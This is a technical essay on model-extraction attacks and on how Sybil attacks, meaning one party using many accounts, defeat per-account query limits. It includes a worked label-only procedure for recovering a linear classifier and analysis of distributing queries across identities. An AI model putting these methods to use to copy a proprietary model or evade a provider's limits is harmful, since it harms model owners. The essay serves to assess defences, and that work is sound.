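# Sybil attacks on the query limits that protect AI models from extraction

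## What a query limit is meant to protect

In model extraction, someone who cannot see a machine-learning model's files copies the model by sending it queries and collecting its answers. The attacker uses the pairs of queries and answers to build a second model that does the same work. Any company that sells access to a model runs this risk, because every customer receives answers that could help build a copy. One common safeguard is to limit how many queries each customer may send. In a Sybil attack, one party gets around the limit by opening many accounts, presenting them as unrelated customers and dividing the queries among them.

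Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that extraction worked on commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then attacked them through the services' public application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which customers' software sends requests. The resulting copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tested. An attacker might copy a model to avoid paying for each query, to learn something about the training data, or to study a spam or fraud filter at leisure before trying to evade it.

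### Two kinds of copy

An attacker may want to copy a model's behaviour or its parameters, the numbers set during training. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides the behavioural goal into task accuracy and fidelity. An attacker who wants a cheap product tries to maximise task accuracy, the probability that the copy gives the correct answer, whatever the original would have answered. Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included, on inputs from a chosen distribution. An attacker who plans to rehearse attacks on the copy needs to maximise fidelity instead. Perfect fidelity on every possible input is called functional equivalence.

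An attacker can at best recover a model's parameters up to functional equivalence, which means finding parameters that produce the same output for every input. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the network's outputs. Reordering the units doesn't change them either. No set of queries can distinguish the resulting networks from the original.

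Even that requires conditions that favor the attacker. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) assumes a fully connected ReLU network and an attacker who knows its architecture, can choose any input, and sees the complete raw outputs in 64-bit arithmetic. It also requires only that the copy's relative error stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, which is slightly looser than exact agreement.

Customers of a commercial language model usually see only the text it produces. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers with this access, who train a smaller model on the victim model's replies and reproduce its abilities without recovering any parameters. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but distilling someone else's model without permission is a form of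 extraction.

A copy made by training seldom matches its original exactly. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a small classifier of clothing pictures, giving the attacker the details of the victim's training, down to the random seeds. The copies still agreed with the victim on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. A thief may not care about the difference, so the number of queries an attack needs depends on what the copy is for and which inputs it must handle well.

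### What the service returns

The answer depends as well on how much each reply gives away. For classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of output:

- the most likely label alone;
- that label with a confidence score;
- the labels and scores of the k most likely classes;
- scores for all classes;
- the logits, which are the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, shows why the level of a query limit matters. With d input features, it has d weights w and one constant β, and its confidence score for an input x is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)). An attacker who receives the score f can compute ln(f/(1 − f)), which equals w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for the whole model.

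If a model returns only its chosen class, each answer tells the attacker only which side of the decision boundary an input is on, so the attacker has to search for the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues found that hiding the confidence scores increased the number of queries needed, by up to a hundred times for some models, but attackers could still make close copies.

Models can also return embeddings or generated text. An embedding is a vector of numbers that represents an input, typically for search or comparison. The research organisation RAND, in its guide *Model Extraction*, rates models with complex outputs such as multimodal embeddings as harder to copy, though still feasible. Generated text carries no scores, but a single reply may provide hundreds of words of training material. The number of queries is therefore a rough measure for language models, since a thousand one-word replies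 and a thousand worked solutions take the same number of queries but differ greatly in their value for training. Providers of language models generally count both requests and tokens, the word fragments that these models read and write.

### What the provider counts

Query complexity, written Q, is the number of queries an attack needs to reach a stated accuracy. Query budget, written B, is the most queries that one identity may make, where an identity is whatever unit the provider counts queries by. Research papers often use "query budget" to mean the total number of queries the attacker makes. Liu and colleagues, for example, set this total at 1,000 for most comparisons and vary it between 100 and 10,000. The two meanings are equivalent only if the attacker has a single identity.

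Providers do not usually publish B as such. They publish rate limits, which cap requests or tokens over a short period, and spending limits, which cap money over a longer one. If an identity may send r queries a day and spend S dollars during a period of T days, and a query costs p dollars, then over that period

B = min(rT, S/p).

In practice, the spending cap usually restricts a customer to fewer queries than the rate limit does. According to its *Rate limits* documentation, the AI developer Anthropic allows at least 1,000 requests a minute per model on its standard tiers. A customer who kept up that rate for 30 days would send 43 million requests. The lowest standard tier has a monthly spending cap of $500, which would cover that many requests only if each cost about a thousandth of a cent.

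The budget B also changes over time. Anthropic's cap resets on the first of each month, so one account gets twelve budgets in a year. According to its *Rate limits* guide, OpenAI raises an organisation's monthly usage limit from $100 to $200,000 once the organisation has paid $1,000 in total.

AI companies set query limits mainly for reasons other than preventing extraction. Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent misuse and accidental overspending, manage capacity, and distribute resources fairly. OpenAI cites abuse, such as flooding the service with requests to overload it. Neither company's document lists extraction as a reason, although RAND treats query limits as a safeguard against it. This may help explain why the limits are so high, since the companies have to leave room for large, honest customers.

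A provider can count by account, by API key (the secret string that a program sends with each request), by IP address, by payment method or by organisation. Practice differs:

- Anthropic sets its limits per organisation.
- OpenAI sets them per organisation and per project, and "not user level".
- Google applies the limits on its Gemini models per project rather than per key, and ties the higher tiers to the billing account behind the project.
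- The French developer Mistral, in its *Usage limits* page, counts by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation.

The unit that a query limit applies to can differ for the same model depending on how customers access it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells Anthropic's models, and its starting limits apply per workspace, according to AWS's *Rate limits*.

Query limits apply to units such as IP addresses and organisations, which don't reliably correspond to individual people. One IP address may serve a whole office. One organisation may be a software firm with thousands of users, and OpenAI advises such firms to set their own limit for each user. In both cases many people share one identity, whereas in a Sybil attack one attacker uses many identities.

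### The Sybil attack

The term "Sybil attack" comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. Earlier writers called it "pseudospoofing", according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. Douceur's paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share storage or calculation with no central operator. These systems protect themselves through redundancy, for instance by keeping the same file on several machines, but this fails if those machines are really one. Douceur therefore distinguishes the entity, which is the actual party, from the identity, which is the lasting label by which others know it. Participants who meet only over a network see identities and have to guess which entities are behind them.

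Without a trusted authority, the only direct evidence that two identities belong to different entities is that together they can do something one entity could not, such as solve two hard computational puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved four results showing how little such tests achieve.

1. An entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants (rounded down).
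2. If the checks do not all happen at once, one entity can pass as any number of participants, because it frees its resources after each check and uses them again for the next.
3. If the system admits newcomers on the word of q existing members, then q colluding entities can admit as many invented ones as they like.
4. If the honest members do not coordinate the times of their checks, even the weakest attacker can obtain one identity for every group of q honest members.

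Preventing Sybil attacks would require participants to have nearly equal resources, every check to run simultaneously across the whole system, and the number of required vouchers to exceed the number of failures. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale and concluded that, without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible in practice.

A company that sells access to a model is a central authority. It issues every account and can refuse or cancel any of them, so Douceur's impossibility result does not apply to it. The company is still vulnerable, because an authority prevents Sybil attacks only if it ensures a one-to-one match between entities and identities. A sign-up form that asks for an email address and a payment card establishes only that the address receives mail and the card can pay, so one person may be able to open several accounts with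 different cards.

Douceur's first two results then have commercial equivalents. If each account costs a fixed sum, a company with a thousand times a student's money can open a thousand times as many accounts. If the provider checks a customer only once, at sign-up, the customer can reuse whatever passed the check to open another account, unless the provider keeps a record and compares new sign-ups against it.

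Douceur also warned about systems that rely implicitly on an authority. One storage system of the time derived part of each machine's identity from its IP address, so its security depended on the central allocation of addresses. Proposed privacy extensions to the internet protocol would have removed much of that protection, though they were unrelated to the storage system. An AI provider that counts queries by IP address or payment card also relies on the network operators and banks that issue them for their own reasons.

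### The budget argument

Anyone who claims that a query limit prevents extraction is relying on three premises:

1. Every useful attack needs at least Q queries.
2. Each identity gets at most B queries.
3. The attacker holds fewer than Q/B identities.

If each account may make B queries, an attacker with k accounts can make at most kB. The attack fails if kB is less than Q, the number of queries needed to make a useful copy of the model. For example, if a useful copy took a million queries and each account could make ten thousand, the limit would protect the model against anyone with fewer than 100 accounts. Query limits also constrain attackers who query a classifier to find inputs that it misclassifies.

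The argument is valid, but its premise that every useful attack needs Q queries is hard to support, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attack that succeeds with n queries shows that Q is at most n, but not that Q is at least n. Better methods lower that upper bound. By also training on unlabelled images, Jagielski and colleagues got a more accurate copy from 250 queries than ordinary training produced from 4,000 on two image tasks.

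Extraction provably takes many queries in some awkward cases. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks of width 3k that output zero on all but a fraction of at most p^−k of inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. In the worst case, an attacker has to try about p^k inputs to find a nonzero output. This makes a functionally equivalent copy hard to extract, but an attacker who only wants a copy that is nearly always right can ignore the exceptions.

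The limit on each identity is the one premise that the provider directly controls, provided it fixes the period over which it counts.

Papers on model extraction usually don't state how many identities they assume an attacker has. Jagielski and colleagues list "bounds on how many queries the adversary may make" among the conditions of access, so the bound applies to the adversary. Liu and colleagues likewise give their attacker a single budget and don't specify a number of accounts. This is harmless when comparing attacks, where the total number of queries is what matters. But it is a mistake to apply the figure to a real service by treating a limit per account as a limit per attacker.

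In the preprint *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, independent researcher Khilar (2026) observes that providers have long defended themselves by flagging individual accounts with unusual queries, but the extraction campaigns they now report run through thousands of accounts.

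## How many queries a label-only attack needs

A budget argument depends on Q, the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. Providers have the best chance of showing that Q is large when they run a label-only oracle, which returns the model's chosen class without scores, because each answer reveals so little. A simple counting argument gives a lower bound on Q for any such model. This bound is close to the number of queries that known attacks use on linear classifiers, but far below the number they use on neural networks. Nobody knows where Q lies between those two figures for neural networks.

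### The counting bound

Suppose an attacker knows that the secret model is one of N candidates, no two of which behave identically, and that each query returns one of C classes. After one query the attacker has seen one of at most C answers. After two queries there are at most C² possible sequences of answers, and after Q queries at most C^Q. The attacker may choose each query in the light of earlier answers, but that doesn't add any sequences. If two candidates would have produced the same sequence, the attacker cannot tell them apart. Identifying the model with certainty therefore requires at least as many sequences as candidates:

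C^Q ≥ N, which means Q ≥ log2 N / log2 C.

A label carries at most log2 C bits, which is one bit for a two-class model and about 3.3 bits for a ten-class model. An attacker gains little by stopping early and guessing. If the N candidates are equally likely, an attacker who stops after Q queries identifies the right one with probability at most C^Q/N, so against a two-class model each skipped query halves the best possible chance of success.

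The same reasoning covers approximate copies. If every pair in a set of N models disagrees on more than a fraction 2ε of inputs, no copy can be within error ε of two of them. A copy that accurate would therefore identify the model it came from, and the inequality applies again. But this N is smaller than the number of models that differ at all, often far smaller, so the minimum number of queries is lower too.

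For neural networks, the number of candidates depends on the parameters. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat a ReLU network as a secret key. If the network has m parameters of 64 bits each and n neurons, the key has 64 × (m − n) bits, because rescaling a neuron has no observable effect. A two-class network with 1,573 parameters and two neurons then has a key of about 100,000 bits. Recovering every bit would take at least 100,000 labels, if every bit affects the network's behaviour. Many of the low-order bits have no practical effect, so an attacker can usually manage with fewer labels.

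### A linear classifier, step by step

A linear classifier with d input features outputs yes if w·x + b is positive and no otherwise. An attacker who sees only these outputs can recover the weights w and the constant b.

1. Find two inputs with different labels and query the point halfway between them. Keep the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeat. Each query halves the interval, so t queries locate the decision boundary to within 2^−t of the starting distance.
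2. Step slightly off the boundary to a point x′. From there, change the first feature alone until the label flips, using binary search again, and record the distance α₁. Do the same for each of the other features.
3. Write r for the unknown value of w·x′ + b. At the i-th flip, r + α_i·w_i = 0, so w_i = −r/α_i. The size of r only rescales the classifier, and the label at x′ reveals its sign.

Suppose the model returns yes when 2x₁ + x₂ > 4, and the attacker starts from (1, 1), where it returns no. Raising x₁ by 0.5 brings the input to the boundary, and so does raising x₂ by 1. The weights are inversely proportional to these distances, so their ratio is 2 to 1. Since (1.5, 1) lies on the boundary, the threshold is 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4, which gives the attacker the whole rule.

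The procedure uses d + 1 binary searches. Each takes about log2(1/ε) queries to reach an error of ε, so the total is of order d log2(1/ε). Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published line searches of this kind in 2005 to reverse-engineer spam filters. Tramèr and colleagues later used them against linear models that return only labels.

An attacker who cannot choose inputs, or doesn't bother to, needs many more. A random input is informative only if the classifiers that still fit the earlier answers disagree about it. Once the copy's error is down to ε, only about one random input in 1/ε falls in the disputed region, and the attacker needs on the order of d informative ones. The total is therefore of order d/ε, which is the standard rate in learning theory for labels without errors. With d = 100 and constants ignored, the two strategies compare like this:

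| Error of the copy | Chosen queries, d log2(1/ε) | Random queries, d/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 332 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 664 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 997 | 100,000 |

Each tenfold improvement in accuracy costs the first attacker another 332 queries and multiplies the second attacker's bill by ten.

Active learning is the study of how a learner should pick the examples it wants labelled, and *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) ties extraction to it. Defenders can use this connection too, because active learning has theorems about what no learner can do. For linear classifiers, the counting bound gives such a limit. The direction of w is a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and the sphere has room for roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) directions far enough apart to count as different models. The logarithm of that number, (d − 1) log2(1/ε), is almost exactly the number of queries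 binary search uses, so an attacker who starts out knowing nothing about the weights cannot do much better.

### Small neural networks

Cryptographers call label-only access the hard-label setting. They study it because neural networks, like block ciphers, alternate secret linear steps with public nonlinear ones. Chen and colleagues were the first to recover complete networks in this setting. Their attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as input, and the target is a two-class ReLU network that computes in 64-bit arithmetic.

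A ReLU network acts as a linear classifier in any region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off. Chen and colleagues started from random points, found the decision boundary by binary search, and recovered the linear rule around each boundary point much as in the procedure above. Different combinations of active and inactive neurons produce different local rules. With n neurons there are up to 2^n combinations, and n + 1 suitable ones are enough to work out every parameter. The attacker can't see which combination applies at a given point, so the researchers used 8 × 2^n starting points to be reasonably sure of covering the ones they needed. They then built candidate networks from selections of n + 1 boundary points and discarded those that failed their checks, including agreement with the victim's labels.

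The number of queries is of order d · 2^n · log2(1/ε), where ε is the precision of the binary search. This roughly matches the result of one of the experiments, which attacked a classifier that separates handwritten zeros from ones and has 784 inputs and two neurons. With 32 starting points, 784 searches for each and about 40 queries per search at a precision of 10^−12, the attack should need about a million queries. It actually took 1.1 million.

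The following table compares some of their totals, at the finest precision they tried for each network, with the counting bound for all 64 bits of every parameter. Each network's name lists, in order, its input size, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and its output size, which is always 1.

| Network | Parameters | Queries used | Counting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-2-2-1, random weights | 75 | 193,000 | 4,500 |
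| 784-2-1, digits 0 and 1 | 1,573 | 1.3 million | 101,000 |
| 3072-2-1, airplanes and automobiles | 6,149 | 5.1 million | 393,000 |
| 25120-4-1, random weights | 100,489 | 107 million | 6.4 million |

Greater precision takes few extra queries, as it did for the linear classifier. On a network with 2,048 inputs and four neurons, searching to 10^−14 instead of 10^−12 raised the number of queries by 14% and cut the largest parameter error by a factor of about 160. Adding neurons raises the number of queries to impractical levels. With 784 inputs and 20 neurons in one layer, the same formula gives about 260 billion queries, while the counting bound is only about a million. The computation grows even faster than the number of queries, roughly as 2 to the power n².

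### Following the bends in the boundary

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) avoid this doubling. They write that the earlier attack needs a polynomial number of queries, although Chen and colleagues' own appendix gives the factor 2^n. Their method relies on the shape of the decision boundary, which is flat inside each linear region and bends where it enters another, because a neuron switches on or off there.

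1. The attacker finds a point on the boundary, then walks along it in a straight line until the boundary turns away. The turning point is called a dual point, since it lies both on the decision boundary and on the surface where some neuron switches.
2. On each side of the bend, the attacker measures which way the boundary faces, using about one binary search per input feature. The two flat pieces meet in a space of d − 2 dimensions that lies entirely within the neuron's switching surface.
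3. One such space isn't enough to fix the surface, but two from the same neuron usually are. In three dimensions, each dual point gives a line, and two lines fix a plane. The attacker tests which dual points fit together and so obtains the neuron's weights, up to their scale and sign.
4. To find the sign, the attacker walks away from a dual point in both directions and compares the distances to the next bend caused by a later layer. The distance tends to be shorter on the side where the neuron is active, because its output then adds to the changes further on. A single comparison can mislead, so the attacker takes a majority vote.
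5. Once a layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs and treat the next layer as if it were the first. Deeper layers need more than two dual points per neuron, because inactive neurons in the layer before hide some of the weights.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They estimate that the earlier attack would have taken 2^256 steps. Their own attack ran in about a day on a 256-core server and recovered most weights to 18 bits of precision or better.

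It was a proof of concept, though. The researchers calculated the boundary's direction from the network itself, which a real attacker could not access, instead of by querying. When attacking each layer, they assumed they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They also left out the time needed to match dual points to neurons, which they estimated at weeks for a naive version.

They report no total number of queries, but they say that early layers took a few thousand dual points and later ones could take millions, because some neurons rarely switch on. Measuring the boundary's direction on both sides of the bend at one dual point takes about 6,000 binary searches, or roughly 250,000 queries at 40 queries a search. A million dual points would then take about 250 billion queries, or more than 470 years at a thousand queries a minute. The counting bound for the same network is about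 18 million queries for all 64 bits of each parameter, and about 5 million for 18 bits.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that the polynomial query count is conditional, because the attack can recover a neuron only if some of the attacker's inputs switch it on and others switch it off. They trained 20-layer networks on pictures of digits and of clothing, and found that the least switchable neurons became exponentially harder to switch with depth. An attacker with N queries will probably never see a neuron switch if it changes state on fewer than one input in N. Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm, since it contributes nothing, but a neuron that is always on affects everything after it, and missing even one such neuron corrupts the recovery of later layers.

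To solve this, they recover the effect of these neurons from bends caused by the next layer, which are easier to find. The resulting copy may not have the original's exact parameters, but it gives the same outputs as long as the stuck neurons stay stuck, which they nearly always do.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, recover each neuron's sign without new queries, using dual points the attacker has already collected. They measure the angle between the neuron's direction and the direction the boundary faces on each side of a bend. Across many bends, this angle varies more on the side where the neuron is active, so the attacker can tell the sign. About 50 dual points per neuron are enough. The older method used 100 to 1,000 and had to walk along the boundary from each one. In a network with five hidden layers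 of 128 neurons each, the new test got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five, excluding neurons that never switched.

With that step solved, they ran the whole attack using only labels. They describe it as the first such demonstration on trained deep networks of this type, because an earlier one by Carlini and colleagues used an artificially constructed network. The copies agreed with their victims on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. The networks were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the test included no pictures, so the result is weak evidence of how the copies would treat real images.

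All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture. Two more preprints, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), aim to drop that assumption.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An attack that succeeds with 250 billion queries gives only an upper bound on Q. A provider that relies on a query budget needs a lower bound, a number of queries below which every attack fails, and no number of published attacks can establish that bound.

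Treating an upper bound as a lower bound has already led to errors in this field. Chen and colleagues note that the four main earlier papers on exact extraction all described returning only labels as a defence, because their own attacks needed the raw outputs. In September 2024, Chen and colleagues' preprint showed that this defence fails for networks with a handful of neurons. Their attack scaled exponentially, which could still have reassured providers, but the following month Carlini and colleagues' preprint described an attack without exponential scaling. In about two years, sign recovery went from an exhaustive search, to hundreds of walks per neuron, to no extra queries.

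Carlini and colleagues' original method needs at least exponentially many queries to recover neurons that almost never switch. Ito and colleagues avoided this lower bound in the same paper by changing the goal from recovering the exact parameters to building a copy that behaves the same on nearly every input. A lower bound for one method or one definition of success doesn't limit an attacker who can change either.

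The counting bound holds for every attack, but it can be far too low to be useful. An attack can match it only if every answer splits the remaining candidates evenly, and sometimes no available query does that. Suppose a model outputs yes for one secret input out of 2^20 (about a million) and no for all the others. Counting gives a minimum of 20 queries, but each no rules out only one candidate, so the attacker may need about a million.

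That larger number is a true lower bound, but it wouldn't protect the provider, because an attacker can make no queries, build a copy that always outputs "no", and be wrong on just one input in a million. The awkward networks that Jagielski and colleagues constructed have the same weakness. These worst-case bounds show that a class of models contains some member that takes many queries to copy exactly. The provider needs to know how many queries it takes to copy its own model well enough to be useful.

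This line of work has no such result for neural networks of practical size. In the CIFAR-10 example, the counting bound and the attack's estimated query count differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, and the true minimum could be anywhere between them.

### What changes on a commercial service

Some of the differences between these experiments and a commercial service favour the provider. The cryptanalytic attacks need fully connected ReLU networks and inputs of arbitrary precision. An ordinary image file allows only 256 levels for each colour of each pixel, so a binary search on one of these values ends after eight queries, far short of a precision of 10^−12. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues attacked was a poor classifier, labelling 52% of test images correctly, against 99.5% for the best system they cite, which uses a different kind of architecture. The figure of 250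 billion queries is not a reliable upper or lower limit for extracting a modern commercial classifier.

The other differences favour the attacker and matter more, because they reduce the number of queries an attack needs.

Few attackers need to recover a model's exact parameters. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack by Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu that used only labels and reached about 93% of its targets' performance on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. A query budget set to prevent exact copying won't stop a partial copy like this if it takes fewer queries than the budget allows.

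**Prior knowledge.** The N in the counting bound is the number of models consistent with what the attacker knows before the first query, so prior knowledge reduces it. Many companies build classifiers by adding one layer of their own to a public network. If the attacker has the same network, only the added layer is secret. With 768 features and two classes, that layer is again a linear classifier, and copying it with 1% error takes on the order of 5,100 chosen queries or 77,000 random ones. The true figure would probably lie between the two, because it is harder to control the features inside a network than to change an input directly.

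Knowledge of the data has a similar effect. Mei and colleagues observe that stealing becomes unnecessary if the attacker already has enough examples from the model's original training distribution, and that attacks with substitute images do well when those images resemble the training data. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that such knowledge explains most of the extractions in the literature that needed few queries. Its examples include Tramèr and colleagues' copy of a small neural network, made with about a thousand queries, and a copy of a sentiment classifier, made with about two thousand. The classifier was based on BERT, a public language model with more than a hundred million parameters. The paper reasons that if extraction and active learning are as similar as researchers say, active learning should need equally few queries, but in practice its results are less impressive.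 It concludes that the attackers' data explains much of the attacks' success, and that the literature has drastically overestimated the attacks.

That is a fair criticism of what the attacks achieve through queries alone, but it offers a provider little reassurance. A provider can't choose its attackers, and a query limit that would stop one with no data may not stop a competitor that has many similar images and a public model to start from.

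A language model's reply carries far more information than a label. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry up to 16.6 bits and a 500-token reply up to 8,300, the equivalent of 2,500 labels from a ten-class classifier. Real text carries much less because it is more predictable, and some of the information it does carry comes from random sampling, which reveals nothing about the model. Even at one useful bit per token, the reply would carry as much information as 150 labels. The counting bound on the number of queries falls in proportion to the useful information in each reply.

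The remaining bound is still large if the goal is to copy parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, so an exact copy would take at least 13 million replies of 500 tokens. In a distillation attack, the attacker trains a model that already writes fluent text instead of copying the victim's parameters, and needs only examples of what the victim does better. The number of examples depends on the skill and on how close the attacker's model already is to the victim. The provider cannot observe how close it is, and no theorem gives a minimum number of examples based on either factor.

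## What splitting queries across identities does to a limit

A cap of B queries per identity stops an attack that needs Q queries only if the attacker has fewer than Q/B identities. An attacker with at least that many can split the queries among them and usually end up with the same copy of the model that one unlimited account would have produced.

### The simulation argument

This result assumes that the answer to a query depends neither on who asks nor on earlier queries. Let f(x) be the answer to query x. Consider any attack that sends Q queries, choosing each one based on the answers so far, and then builds a copy. Suppose the attacker has k identities, where k is Q/B rounded up.

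1. The attacker sends the first B queries through the first identity, the next B through the second, and so on. No identity exceeds its budget.
2. The first query x₁ gets the answer f(x₁), just as it would from a single account.
3. If the first i answers match those that a single account would have received, the attack chooses the same next query and gets the same answer. By induction, all Q answers match.
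4. The attack builds its copy from the queries and answers alone, so the copy is the same too.

Copying the linear classifier with 100 features took 664 chosen queries to reach 1% error. If each account may make 100 queries, the attack needs seven accounts, the last of which makes only 64. Cutting the limit to 50 raises the number to 14, while a better attack that used 300 queries would need only three accounts at the original limit.

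Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, studies services that add random noise when they search a customer's documents for a language model. The paper proves that if k accounts may make n queries each, their pooled results have the same probability distribution as those of one user with kn queries. The proof assumes that the service draws fresh noise for every query and that all the accounts search the same documents. The provider can't observe the pooling because it happens after the service has returned the results.

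An attacker can combine answers from several accounts even if some are wrong, as long as every account gets the same answer to the same query. *DAWN* (2019) describes a scheme that watermarks the answers so that the provider can later recognise a copy of its model, and a set of inputs gets the same labels whether one client or several submit it. By contrast, *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) describes a defence that transforms the answers differently for each account, so two accounts that send the same query get different answers.

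The argument also assumes that the accounts carry out one plan. *FDINet* (2023) defines a distributed extraction attack as one in which a central adversary builds one set of queries and divides it among the clients it controls, so that each has only a light load. Accounts that run separate attacks and pool the results gain less. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) tested a monitor that estimates how much of a model users have extracted. In one experiment, after 1,000 queries per user, the estimate was 28% for a single attacker, 51% for three who colluded and 69% for five. Five times the queries gave about two and a half times the estimated extraction, probably because the attackers' queries partly overlapped.

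### Rate limits and waiting time

A query budget that resets slows an attack but doesn't stop it. An account limited to 100 queries a month needs seven monthly allowances to make the 664 queries, while seven such accounts can make them within one month. If each identity may send r queries a day, k identities need Q/(kr) days to send Q queries. At 1,000 queries a day per account, a million queries take 1,000 days with one account and ten days with 100 accounts.

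Delay protects a model if the model loses its value before the attack ends. A delay of a thousand days might be long enough, but ten days probably isn't. Even the attack on the CIFAR-10 network, which would need an estimated 250 billion queries, becomes much faster with more accounts. At a thousand queries a minute, one account would need more than 470 years, while a thousand accounts, each querying at that rate, would finish in less than six months.

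That calculation assumes the attacker always has enough queries ready to keep every account busy. In a binary search, the attacker can't choose the next query until the last answer arrives, so a second account would sit idle. Learning theorists therefore count rounds as well as queries. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) defines round complexity as the number of batches of queries a learner sends, where the learner sees the answers to one batch before choosing the next.

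An attacker can save rounds by making more queries. Instead of testing the midpoint of an interval, the attacker can cut it into many equal parts and test every cut at once. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, prove that finding an item in a sorted list of n items within R rounds takes on the order of R · n^(1/R) queries, and that no method can do substantially better. For a single search over 2^20 positions, about a million, cutting the interval into equal parts gives these totals:

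| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 4 | 31 | 124 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 |
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

Going from 20 rounds to five costs only 55 extra queries, but going from two rounds to one costs more than a million.

If an attack has R rounds and each answer takes time τ to arrive, the attack lasts at least as long as the larger of Q/(kr) and Rτ. Extra accounts reduce Q/(kr) but not Rτ.

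On a typical service, this minimum is very short. To copy the linear classifier, the attacker first finds one point on the boundary, which takes about seven rounds. The searches along the 100 features don't depend on each other, so the attacker can run them in parallel in another seven rounds. At one second per answer, the 14 rounds take 14 seconds.

A provider could lengthen the attack to two weeks, however many accounts the attacker had, by returning answers only once a day. But an attacker willing to make about 10,000 queries could instead cut each interval into 100 parts at once and finish in two days. Random queries, which also take on the order of 10,000 at this accuracy, need only one round. The delay would also make every honest customer wait a day for each answer.

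### What to count

The number of units an attacker controls, k, depends on which unit the provider counts queries by. If each unit has a limit of B queries and m honest people share it, each honest person gets B/m queries on average and the attacker gets kB, which is km times as many. A provider would like both k and m to be one, but among the available units, those with a lower k tend to have a higher m.

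Limits on each IP address restrict ordinary users who share an address, but an attacker can get around them easily. IPv4, the older and still common type of address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, so internet providers put many households or phones behind a single one. In *One IP address, many users*, written for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed put the number of users behind one address at hundreds or even thousands. If each address is limited to 1,000 queries a day, a thousand subscribers who share one get an average of one query each, while an attacker with 100 addresses gets 100,000. Addresses are also easy to collect. Giotsas and Fayed gathered examples for their study by subscribing to several virtual private network (VPN) services and recording the addresses their connections received.

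Websites that use Cloudflare rate-limited addresses that internet providers share among customers three times as often as other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's scoring labelled less of the traffic from shared addresses as automated, on average 7% against 13.1% for other addresses. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on shared addresses, so these limits affect users there more. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier that distinguished shared addresses, VPN addresses and ordinary ones with 98% accuracy. A provider could therefore give shared addresses a higher limit, but an attacker who connected through one would get the higher limit too.

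Keys and projects have a different weakness, because customers create them themselves. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, an organisation can create up to 2,000 projects by default. If a provider allowed 100 queries per project and set no other limit, one organisation could make 200,000 queries, enough to copy the linear classifier about 300 times. OpenAI avoids this by also limiting the organisation.

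Counting queries by organisation reduces k, the number of identities an attacker can use, but raises m, the limit on each. If one of a software firm's thousands of users is extracting the model, that user's queries are a small part of the firm's traffic, and only the firm can limit that user. People who share a subscription also look like one heavy user, and a provider that raises the limit to accommodate them gives a lone attacker the same allowance.

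### Budgets for leaked information

A limit on the number of queries counts all answers equally, although some reveal far more than others. A provider could instead estimate how much each answer reveals and cap the total. Differential privacy has well-developed methods for this kind of accounting, and researchers in the field have studied what happens when several users pool their answers.

A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

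Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

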